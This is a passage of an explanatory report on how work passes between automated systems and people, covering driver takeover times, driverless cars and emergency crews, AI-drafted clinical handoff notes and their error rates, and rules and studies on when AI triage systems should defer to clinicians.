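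Some designs for autonomous ships also keep an operator on standby on shore until the system requests help. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, mapped the points where operators are likely to take unsafe actions and found them concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

### How much warning does a driver need?

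Cars that drive themselves on highways may let the driver look away from the road if the driver can take over on request. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for one such system, which keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", and keep driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down and stop, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts to do so. After a severe failure, it can begin to stop immediately.

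Experiments suggest that 10 seconds is enough for most drivers to get their hands on the wheel. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet and less time when the situation was urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and the slowest took 25.7 seconds.

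In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again. The distances below show how far a car travels in these times at 130 km/h.

| Event | Time | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average driver takes over | 2.7 seconds | 98 meters |
| Car may start to stop if the driver has not responded | 10 seconds | 361 meters |
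| Slowest driver takes over without an emergency | 25.7 seconds | 928 meters |
| Drivers steer steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.3 to 1.4 kilometers |

Some of these times are longer than safety requires. The slowest drivers had no reason to hurry, and a slightly unsteady car on an empty road is in little danger. But a short average can understate the time drivers need, because they react faster and make worse decisions when they have less time. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

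The UN rule is meant to prevent a driver from taking over without looking. During a transition demand, hands on the wheel count as a takeover only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. This is a little like read-back, because the sender checks the receiver before handing over, but it is a weaker check, since a driver can look at the road without understanding why the car is handing over. The standard 10 seconds also best suits problems that the car detects early. If the sensors don't detect an obstacle until it is 100 meters away, the driver has much less time, so the car must be able to brake on its own.

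### Driverless cars and emergency crews

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so when its software can't decide what to do, it sends a request to remote staff. If it stops in front of a fire engine, the crew may have to deal with it too, although they never agreed to take over from the car. Both groups start out knowing less about what the car has been doing than a driver in the front seat would.

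California requires companies to give emergency services a plan that covers what their crews need to know. Much of it is procedural knowledge:

- How to reach a remote operator, who must be available whenever the car is in service.
- How to tell whether the car is in autonomous mode, how to turn that mode off where possible, and how to make sure that it is off.
- How to move the car off the road safely, including any hazards from an electric battery.

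Like many emergency procedures, a plan of this kind is weaker because people seldom use it. A firefighter may meet a stopped driverless car once a year, and each company's car works differently.

In an early case from April 2022, reported by Wired, a San Francisco fire engine heading to a fire pulled into the opposite lane to pass a double-parked garbage truck. A car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was in that lane and stayed where it was. The engine got past after the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. Cruise said that its car had yielded correctly and contacted remote staff, and that the engine moved on about 25 seconds after meeting it. The car could have done what Cruise said and still blocked the engine. A human driver would probably have reversed, and 25 seconds is a short time for remote staff to understand the scene and find a way out.

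In August 2023, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said that her department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Cruise disputed a fire department report that two of its stopped cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. The company said that one car had left the scene, that traffic could pass the other, and that its video showed the ambulance leaving as soon as the patient was on board. The 55 reports show that the problem recurred, but not how much time crews lost.

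A California law passed in 2024 requires driverless-car companies, from July 2026, to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote person. Officials can also order a company to move its cars out of an area or keep them away, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply, so a fire commander can clear a street without learning how to turn off the cars.

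### When every car sends a request at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service.

Three days later, Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. This is the company's own account, but it has little reason to invent a failure of its remote service.

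Invented numbers show how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 40 remote staff take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary evening 20 a minute arrive, and the staff are idle three quarters of the time. In a power cut the rate rises to 120. The backlog then grows by 40 a minute, and after 15 minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point will wait

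600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes.

Real queues would be less neat, since a waiting car sends no new requests but may block others that do. The example still shows why staffing for the average day fails. If one car has difficulty with a dark junction, the next car probably will too, so the requests come together.

When nobody answered, the cars stayed where they were by default. That is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopped at dark junctions block traffic, including fire engines. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which should mean fewer requests for help. It also said it would update its training for emergency crews. The other solution would be to hire enough staff for the worst hour, but they would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time and might get out of practice.

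Remote staff can help only if the software recognizes that it needs them. Suppose highway patrol cars spread out across a freeway to hold back traffic. A human driver would understand that the police are controlling traffic. A driverless car whose software detects only slow vehicles might try to pass them without alerting remote staff, and a phone line or voice link would not stop it unless somebody noticed in time.

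Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a strong safety record, even allowing for the source, but crash rates don't measure how long a stopped car delays an ambulance. To measure such delays, regulators could require companies to report how long remote staff take to answer cars and emergency crews, both on average and in the worst hour of each month.

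## What is lost or added when AI writes the handoff?

Language models can now write patient handoff notes, and reviewers often rate their drafts as highly as doctors' own notes. The drafts still leave things out and sometimes include things that nobody recorded, so hospitals ask a doctor or nurse to check each one. In a recent trial, doctors removed most of a model's invented statements but missed most of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Checking also uses some of the time that drafting saves. Less obviously, the drafts can lack advice that a departing colleague would have written, because much of it was never recorded.

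### From record to draft

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University have used a model to draft nursing handoff notes since October 2024. When a nurse selects a patient, the hospital's software fetches data from systems such as the laboratory's and the blood bank's. It sends the data for each section of the note to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions for that section, such as to summarize the reason for admission or to mark abnormal blood results from the past 48 hours. The nurse then corrects the draft and clicks a button to confirm it.

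Other systems start from speech. They transcribe a spoken handoff and sort its contents under the headings of a checklist.

A draft can go wrong in at least four ways. The table shows them in a draft that the model produces at 19:00 for the woman with the chest infection.

| Error | What happened | Text of the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Her blood pressure was 84 before the crew gave fluid. | "Blood pressure 108." |
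| Invention | Nobody asked about allergies. | "No known allergies." |
| Stale fact | Her 18:00 blood test came back at 18:40. | "Blood test result pending." |
| Lost provenance | Her daughter thinks she takes a blood thinner, but no prescription confirms it. | "Takes a blood thinner." |

People make all four errors too, but a receiver can ask a nurse where she heard about the blood thinner. If an AI draft has no citations, the receiver has to search the record for the source.

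The software's settings make some omissions predictable. In Taipei, the model receives only the past eight hours of vital signs. Even if somebody had typed the 84 into the record, the draft for the night shift would probably have left it out.

### The first tests

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested software that drafted handoff notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. The software copied test results, vital signs and drugs by fixed rules, and used the language model Llama 2 to write the narrative, including the history and the plan. Llama 2 could process only about 3,000 words at once, so a smaller model first picked the sentences most likely to matter, and the narrative could not include anything that the smaller model left out.

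Three emergency doctors compared the model's handoff notes with physicians' notes for 50 patients. On a five-point safety scale, the model's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' 4.50. The doctors saw no life-threatening errors and rated the few invented details as nearly harmless. They were more worried about gaps and faulty reasoning. About 9 percent of their completeness ratings and 7 percent of their logic ratings for the model's notes marked a significant risk to the patient, compared with none for the physicians' notes. The three doctors had also helped prepare the notes used to train the model. No ward doctors, who would receive these notes, took part in the scoring.

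Automated measures gave the opposite ranking. One that checks how well a note agrees with the source records gave the model 0.69 and the physicians 0.46. Hartman and colleagues explain that physicians use shorthand, which these measures penalize, and often add knowledge that the source notes do not contain. A hospital that relied on the automated score would therefore mark its physicians down partly for giving the ward new information.

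*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these, 42 contained invented information, 47 omitted something clinically relevant, and only 33 were free of errors. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. But inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, where the next team looks for what to do and when to call for help.

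### Newer drafts

More recent systems have done better. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* describes a Stony Brook University study of 60 hospital stays lasting one to three weeks. Reviewers preferred the model's discharge summary in 95 percent of cases and found fewer omissions in it than in the human version. Both versions contained errors, and there was no significant difference in how harmful the errors seemed. Long stays probably suit a model well, because few doctors have time to reread three weeks of notes.

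A model's drafts can score well on average even when a few are bad. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found no difference in total quality scores between the two kinds of summary at a Dutch hospital. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3 percent of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's 292 summaries outright.

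Every night for ten weeks, an AI system at Stanford emailed 11 hospital doctors a new draft discharge summary for each patient, with citations to the patient's record. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the doctors used the drafts in 57 percent of 384 discharges. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, flagging omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and made-up information in 2 percent.

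Some of the Stanford omissions concerned diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses. A draft that leaves these out can start diagnostic momentum, because the ward gets a firmer diagnosis than any doctor made. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026), on a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, reports that senior doctors in Britain have also warned that AI summaries could lose clinically relevant information.

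The fall in fabrications from 42 percent to 2 percent probably overstates the progress. The San Francisco researchers searched for errors, while the Stanford doctors rated fewer than a tenth of the 1,274 drafts and could flag only the errors they noticed.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department that tested what doctors notice. For the 117 children who completed the trial, doctors prepared 59 discharge documents from standard templates and 58 from a language model's drafts.

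| Error in the drafts | Total | Caught by doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) |

An added symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but an expanded abbreviation looks harmless. Suppose the emergency doctor writes "PE not excluded" about the woman with the chest infection, meaning pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). If the AI draft expands this to "pleural effusion not excluded", it still reads sensibly because fluid around the lung is common with a chest infection, and the ward would look for fluid instead of a clot.

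The trial was small and covered one department, and its analysis did not include 36 of the 153 children. Reviewers did not rate any discrepancy in the final records as seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document equally well. Still, the gap between the two catch rates is large, and a simple remedy is to let software expand abbreviations only from a hospital-approved list.

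The trial also shows why a hospital can't judge how well doctors check drafts by counting their edits. Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to compare a sample of confirmed notes with the records.

Even a reviewer who notices an error may fail to remove it. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, published in the newsletter rationals, describes a 2025 case in London in which a healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record wrongly listed type 2 diabetes, likely angina and a set of drugs, and named a hospital that does not exist. A member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The day after the invitation arrived,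 a nurse looked at his record during a routine blood test and questioned the entry.

Better models will make errors rarer, which helps patients but makes checking harder. If one in 50 notes contains a serious error, a nurse who confirms six notes a shift will encounter one about every eight shifts. On the other shifts, careful reading will turn up nothing important, and the nurse may well start to skim.

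### Time saved and time spent checking

In Taipei, notes took 63 seconds less on average after the model was introduced. Two smaller experiments used test cases. In South Korea, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's help. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit drafts or write from scratch, and 17 completed the exercise.

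| Place | Document | Change in time per document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taipei | Nursing handoff note | 63 seconds less |
| South Korea | Emergency discharge note | 37.5 seconds less (medians of 69.5 and 32) |
| Kyoto | Discharge summary | 59 seconds less, but possibly anywhere from 151 less to 32 more |
| Kyoto | Referral letter | Longer |
| Stanford | Discharge summary | 2.9 minutes less, not significant |

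Chen and colleagues estimate that the model could save 474 to 981 hours a month across the three Taipei hospitals, at a cost of about $2,000. Their estimate seems to count each patient only once a month, although nurses write a note for most patients on every shift. Nurses wrote 106,863 notes in October 2024, and cutting 63 seconds from each would save nearly 1,900 hours.

But the comparison has only one month of data from before the change and no hospital without the model. The figures on checking are weaker still. Chen and colleagues report separate times for the model to generate a draft and for the nurse to review it. Generation time is almost exactly 15 percent of review time in all 27 combinations of hospital, shift and month. Real measurements would vary more, so Chen and colleagues probably split a measured total using a fixed ratio. The figures therefore don't show how carefully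 the nurses read the drafts.

Nurses revised between 51 and 86 percent of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. One hospital's counts of revised drafts are identical for October and November on all three shifts, which looks like a copying mistake. The revision rates also don't distinguish corrections to clinical content, such as a drug dose, from changes to punctuation.

Saving 63 seconds does not leave much time for verification. If a nurse needs 30 seconds to find the source of a doubtful statement in the record, two searches use up nearly all of it. With a citation that opens the right entry in ten seconds, the nurse could check six statements in the same time. Provenance therefore affects whether the nurse has time to check statements, as well as whether checking is possible.

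Doctors tend to overestimate how much time the drafts save them. At Stanford, nearly a third of the doctors thought each draft saved them more than 15 minutes. They reported less exhaustion, with the average score falling from 1.75 to 1.20, so the drafts may have made the work less tiring without making it much faster. Three of the ten who answered the survey found the work more mentally demanding.

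Editing doesn't always improve an AI draft, either. In the Korean study, reviewers rated completeness at 4.03 out of 5 for notes physicians wrote unaided, 4.23 for edited AI drafts and 4.34 for unedited ones, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. The physicians may have cut details on purpose, since a shorter note is easier to read.

### Combining a log with a person's report

Most of these systems work from the record alone. Bishop and colleagues used their hospital-like video game to test combining a record with what the departing worker remembers. Each of the 13 students left behind an unfinished task, a log of their actions and a written report. The reports contained mistakes but covered the dialogue, which the accurate logs left out.

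Their software combines the two accounts in five steps:

1. It turns both accounts into facts of fixed types, such as where a patient is or what a patient needs. Fixed rules convert the log, and a language model helps to convert the report.
2. It matches facts about the same person or item, working out for instance who "someone to the north" must be.
3. It labels each fact as confirmed by both accounts, present in only one, or in conflict. It keeps both sides of a conflict.
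4. It removes stale facts. If Lily needed a medicine and later received it, the need disappears.
5. A language model writes the report from the remaining facts, concentrating on unfinished tasks.

Bishop and colleagues scored each report by the searching it would spare a successor. The successor needs three things for every patient: the patient's location, the patient's need, and the location of the item or person that will meet it. Finding each one without a report has a cost, C. A report saves

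P × C,

where P is 1 for an exact answer, 0 for a missing or wrong one, and somewhere in between for a vague one. For a vague location,

P = 1 − (rooms that fit the description ÷ rooms to search).

If a successor would have to search five rooms and the report narrows the search to two of them, P is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each false statement adds a misinformation cost, equal to the cost of finding that kind of fact without a report. The combined cost of relying on a report is then

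(total search cost − cost saved) + 3 × misinformation cost.

The factor of 3 reflects a judgment that acting on a false fact is about three times as bad as not knowing. For example, if a perfect report would save 600 units, and the actual report saves 450 and contains 40 units of misinformation, the combined loss is (600 − 450) + (3 × 40) = 270.

The table gives the medians for the 13 tasks. The "plain" summaries come from a model that received the log and the student's report without the first four steps.

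| Report | Misinformation cost | Combined cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Plain summary, GPT-4.1-mini | 180 | 773 |
| Five-step method, GPT-4.1-mini | 46 | 370 |
| Five-step method, log only, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 275 |
| Five-step method, GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 233 |
| Plain summary, GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 203 |

With the small model, the five-step reports saved a median of 549 units, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. The plain summaries saved about as much as the five-step reports but contained four times as much misinformation, because the model repeated the students' mistakes and added new ones. With a newer and stronger model, the five-step method lost its advantage, and the plain summaries saved the most without adding misinformation. A hospital with access to a current model would have little reason to build the five steps for accuracy alone.

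The labels might still be useful to an auditor, who could trace every fact to its source. But the software doesn't display them, so a successor reading the finished report still can't tell a fact confirmed by the log from one that a student half remembered. Bishop and colleagues suggest displaying the labels in future.

Leaving out the student's report gave a lower combined cost with the small model (275 instead of 370), even though including it saved significantly more searching. The extra facts came with extra mistakes, which the formula multiplies by three. If false facts were no worse than missing ones, the two versions would be roughly level, judging by the medians. Whether to include a person's memory therefore depends on how much damage a false statement does. In a hospital, a wrong allergy could do far more than three times as much harm as an unknown one.

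The experiment can't show what would happen on a hospital ward. The players were students in an artificial game. Nobody took over their tasks, so the savings are estimates. The log was always right, unlike many medical records. Bishop and colleagues also deliberately left dialogue out of the log, which made the human reports more valuable than they would be beside a fuller record.

### What no log contains

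The scoring gives no credit for strategy, which made up about a third of the clauses in the students' reports. One student advised taking one patient at a time but remembering all the medicines, because the successor would need them again. Others warned that most patients would send the successor off with a message and expect an answer. A successor might find such advice more useful than a room number, but a report full of it would score close to zero. A manager who looked only at the scores might decide that people should stop writing reports.

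The change in Taipei shows how this could happen without anyone deciding it. Nurses used to write the recommendations on the handoff form themselves, and now the model writes them based on the record. The new form still has a blank space for anything else, but a busy nurse can easily confirm a fluent paragraph and leave that space empty. For the woman with the chest infection, the model could recommend watching her oxygen level, but it could not pass on that she pulls her mask off unless her daughter is there if the day nurse had never typed that in.

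The record may also become less complete. The physicians in Hartman's study added information to their notes that no earlier note contained, and the next team could then read it. If staff mostly confirm drafts, they add less of this information, and less is available for later drafts. Writing a note may also remind some people of a test they forgot. None of these studies measured either effect.

Bishop and colleagues propose that software reconstruct the task state and people supply intentions, strategy and warnings. The handoff would keep the person's words as written and mark them as unverified. This design seems sensible for hospitals, and the person's part should include the events that would make them call for help or change the plan. A form could require one sentence about these events before the nurse can confirm the draft, although some nurses would come to enter "none" routinely.

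A model can also help people give a handoff without writing it for them. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, built an assistant for handoff training in Los Angeles. It listened while pairs of medical students and new doctors practiced handing a patient from the operating room to intensive care, then highlighted the checklist items nobody had mentioned. This targets the biggest loss in spoken handoffs, the facts that senders never say, while the sender is still in the room.

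The 20 trainees found the assistant no more or less demanding than a paper checklist. Its notes contained 3.6 errors on average. The trainees discussed these errors afterwards and said they made them more critical of AI. The study used surveys and interviews to assess what they had learned, so it doesn't show whether their later handoffs became more complete. On a real ward, if the assistant wrongly listed an item as missing, the sender would lose a few seconds repeating it, but if it wrongly ticked an item off, probably nobody would go back to it.

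## When should an AI system pass a case to a person?

In Taipei, a nurse confirms every note that the model drafts, but nobody reads every answer that a chatbot gives a patient. A system that handles cases by itself needs a rule for deferral, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the errors it would prevent. This works only if the system estimates its own errors accurately and the reviewer has time to examine the case properly. In one 2026 test, chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and gave a high confidence rating every time.

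### The basic rule

Suppose the woman with the chest infection has gone home, and the hospital's AI system answers her messages. She writes that she is more breathless than yesterday. The system can reply by itself or pass the message to a nurse.

Let p be the chance that the system's reply is wrong, L the cost of a wrong reply, r the share of wrong replies that the nurse would catch, and c the cost of the nurse's review. If the system replies, the expected cost is p × L. If it defers, the hospital pays for the review and for the errors that the nurse misses:

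c + (1 − r) × p × L.

Deferral is cheaper when p × L × r is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c ÷ (r × L).

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review and the reviewing nurse catches 60 percent of errors, the system should pass a case to the nurse when the chance of an error is above 1 ÷ (0.6 × 50), or about 3.3 percent.

| Chance of error | Expected cost if the system replies | Expected cost if it defers |
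| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

So the system should pass on a message even when it has a 95 percent chance of being right. The threshold for the chance of error also depends on the subject. For a question about a dressing, where a mistake might cost 5, it rises to 33 percent. For a possible emergency, where a mistake might cost 1,000, it falls to about 0.2 percent. A hospital that uses one threshold for all messages will review too many harmless messages and too few dangerous ones.

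The rule assumes that the nurse never makes a correct reply worse. If the nurse wrongly changes 1 percent of correct replies, at the same cost of 50 each, the threshold rises from 3.3 to about 4.9 percent.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the system can only estimate it. The estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 5 percent of the replies with an estimated 5 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong. If the system estimates 2 percent when the true figure is 6 percent, it keeps the message at an expected cost of 3.0, compared with 2.2 if a person had reviewed it.

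Error estimates can also be right on average but useless for deciding which cases to pass on. Suppose a system gets 1 percent of 900 messages about common problems wrong, and 20 percent of 100 messages about rare ones. That makes 29 errors in 1,000 messages, or 2.9 percent. If the system estimates a 2.9 percent chance of error for every message, its estimates are right on average, but they all fall below the 3.3 percent threshold, so it defers nothing. Passing the 100 rare cases to a person would have caught 12 errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI models that read medical images, cites research in which this kind of uneven calibration made deferral harmful for under-represented conditions while overall calibration looked good.

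In the psychiatric test, the chatbots' confidence ratings were a poor guide to which cases a person should see. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented cases, asking how urgently the person needed help. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 percent of 1,665 answers. A system that deferred whenever confidence was lower would have passed on about 73 answers, none of them among the 23 under-triaged emergencies. The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers overstated the urgency. Over-triage usually does less harm, but deferring on lower confidence would have caught at most about 73 of those errors.

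### Overloaded reviewers and slow reviews

Lowering the threshold for passing cases to a person can let more errors through, because every extra case takes up the reviewer's time. Suppose that of 1,000 messages a day, 100 have a 10 percent chance of error and 900 have a 2 percent chance, which makes 28 errors in all. If the nurse reviews only the 100 riskier messages and catches 60 percent of their errors, she stops 6. If the system passes on all 1,000 and she has to skim them, her catch rate might fall to 20 percent. She would then stop 5.6 errors, slightly fewer than before, while reviewing ten times as many messages.

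The catch rate therefore depends on the threshold, and a hospital has to measure it at the workload the threshold produces. It should also plan for the busiest hour, when many requests may arrive at once, as they did from driverless cars during the San Francisco power cut.

Deferral can also harm a patient who has to wait. If the wait adds an average penalty of 4, the total penalty for deferral is 5 before counting any errors, and the threshold rises from 3.3 to 16.7 percent. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which tested invented cases, Britain's NHS 111 online symptom checker under-triaged one of five emergencies, recommending a call with a nurse instead of the emergency department for a sudden form of glaucoma. The nurse could catch the mistake, but this form of glaucoma can damage sight within hours.

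The higher threshold seems to favor letting the system handle more urgent cases alone. A better solution is to include an interim action, as a complete escalation rule for staff does. The system can alert the nurse while telling the breathless woman to call an ambulance now.

For less urgent messages, the system can also ask a question before deciding. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.2 and the answer reduces the chance of error from 6 percent to 1 percent. Asking and then replying has an average penalty of 0.7, compared with 2.2 for deferring. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) proposes testing medical models on all three options, because counting how often a model declines to decide doesn't distinguish asking for a missing fact from deferring. It warns that needless deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' work.

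Models often fail to ask for more information when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms that became more complete in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5 percent of answers, even though the researchers had told them to be brief, safe and focused on action. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because another model assigned each answer to a single category and could have classed an answer that gave advice and then asked a question as advice. However, a frightened person may act on the advice in such an answer before reaching the question.

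### Learning to defer

A confidence rule is based only on the system's weaknesses, while learning to defer, which *MPD²-Router* (2026) traces back to 2018, also accounts for the person's. Suppose an AI model is right on 80 percent of possible fractures and radiologists on 75 percent, while for possible pneumonias the model is right on 90 percent and radiologists on 97 percent. A confidence rule would send the possible fractures to radiologists, because the model is less sure of them. A system trained on the model's and the radiologists' past results would keep the possible fractures and send the possible pneumonias.

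To train such a system, researchers collect cases for which they know the diagnostic model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A second, usually smaller model then learns to send each new case to either the diagnostic model or the person, depending on which is more likely to be right, after allowing for the cost of a review. The diagnostic model can stay unchanged, which helps hospitals that have bought a product they can't modify.

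One well-known version is CoDoC, which chooses between a model and a clinical team. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as research on a hypothetical medical setting, and most later studies also simulated the human readers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Its system could accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who could also see the AI's answer.

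| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's answer | 92.3% |
| Learning to defer, two choices | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, three choices | 97.5% |

With three choices, the system passed 38 percent of the decisions to a radiologist and cut errors from about 8 per 100 to 2.5. With only two, it did no better than the AI alone. The researchers suspect the two-choice version learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. The extra choice still helped a surprising amount, given that radiologists who saw the AI's answer were barely more accurate overall than those who didn't. The three-choice system also did best on two larger datasets, but for those the researchers had to simulate both the AI's answers and the radiologists who saw them.

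The 38 percent may also save less work than it seems to. The system did just as well when it was given only the name of the condition, so it could have worked from a fixed list of who should judge each condition. If such a list assigns five of the 14 conditions to radiologists, they still have to open every X-ray. The accuracy figures also treat a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm as equally bad, which the basic rule is meant to prevent by taking into account how serious each error is.

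### When people know that the AI has deferred

Studies of this kind assume that people would decide the same way if a system had just deferred to them, which was not the case for the radiologists in that data set. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians, who had to choose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathing trouble that might come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

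Working alone, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time. When they saw a wrong AI prediction, this fell to 50 percent. Instead of the wrong prediction, another group saw a message saying that the model deferred to them, and their accuracy was between these two figures. But they left out more treatments the patient needed than clinicians working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

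Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that the model's assessment could be positive or negative. If so, a warning in the training was not enough. Tiredness may also have played a part, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

A hospital may therefore overestimate its reviewers' catch rate if it measures the rate before installing the system. If the rate drops from 60 to 45 percent, the threshold in the basic rule rises from 3.3 to 4.4 percent. A more specific message, such as "pneumonia not excluded, please check", might help, but the experiment did not include one.

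### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot, on January 7, 2026. One of its purposes is to recommend how urgently someone should see a clinician. The chatbot has no nurse to hand an emergency to, so it can pass the case on only by persuading the user to go to hospital.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the chatbot from January 9 to 11. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with findings such as blood tests and one without, for a total of 60 cases. They ran each case 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and comments from friends or family about how serious the problem was. In each of the 960 runs, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to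 the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 answers (52 percent) for which the emergency department was the only correct choice. It also told 65 percent of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

All 64 answers concerned two illnesses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Across both sets, it under-triaged 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17 percent. Neither this rate nor the 33 of 64 is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers picked. The results do suggest that the chatbot did worse when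 the danger came from how the illness was likely to progress.

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man or woman who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly high. Fast breathing normally lowers this level, so a rise can be a warning that the patient is tiring. Several answers listed the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. One answer described the carbon dioxide result as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised waiting, and no rule made the result a threshold for escalation.

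The researchers also tested when a banner with a suicide helpline appeared. In one case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when the message included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. These counts are in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*.

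| Patient's suicidal thoughts | Answers with the banner |
| --- | --- |
| Active, with a method in mind | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active, without a method | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 2 of 32 (6%) |

The banner appeared less often for patients with a method in mind than for those without one, but it appeared least often for passive thoughts, which usually carry the lowest risk. All 16 banners in the top row come from a single case, and all 23 in the middle row come from one scenario. The counts are therefore good evidence that the banner was unreliable, but weak evidence that it became less reliable as the risk rose. The unreliability is serious in itself, because the banner was missing from 80 of the 96 answers to people who had a method in mind.

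### Criticism and newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's format "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first, which ruled out asking when that is often the best option.

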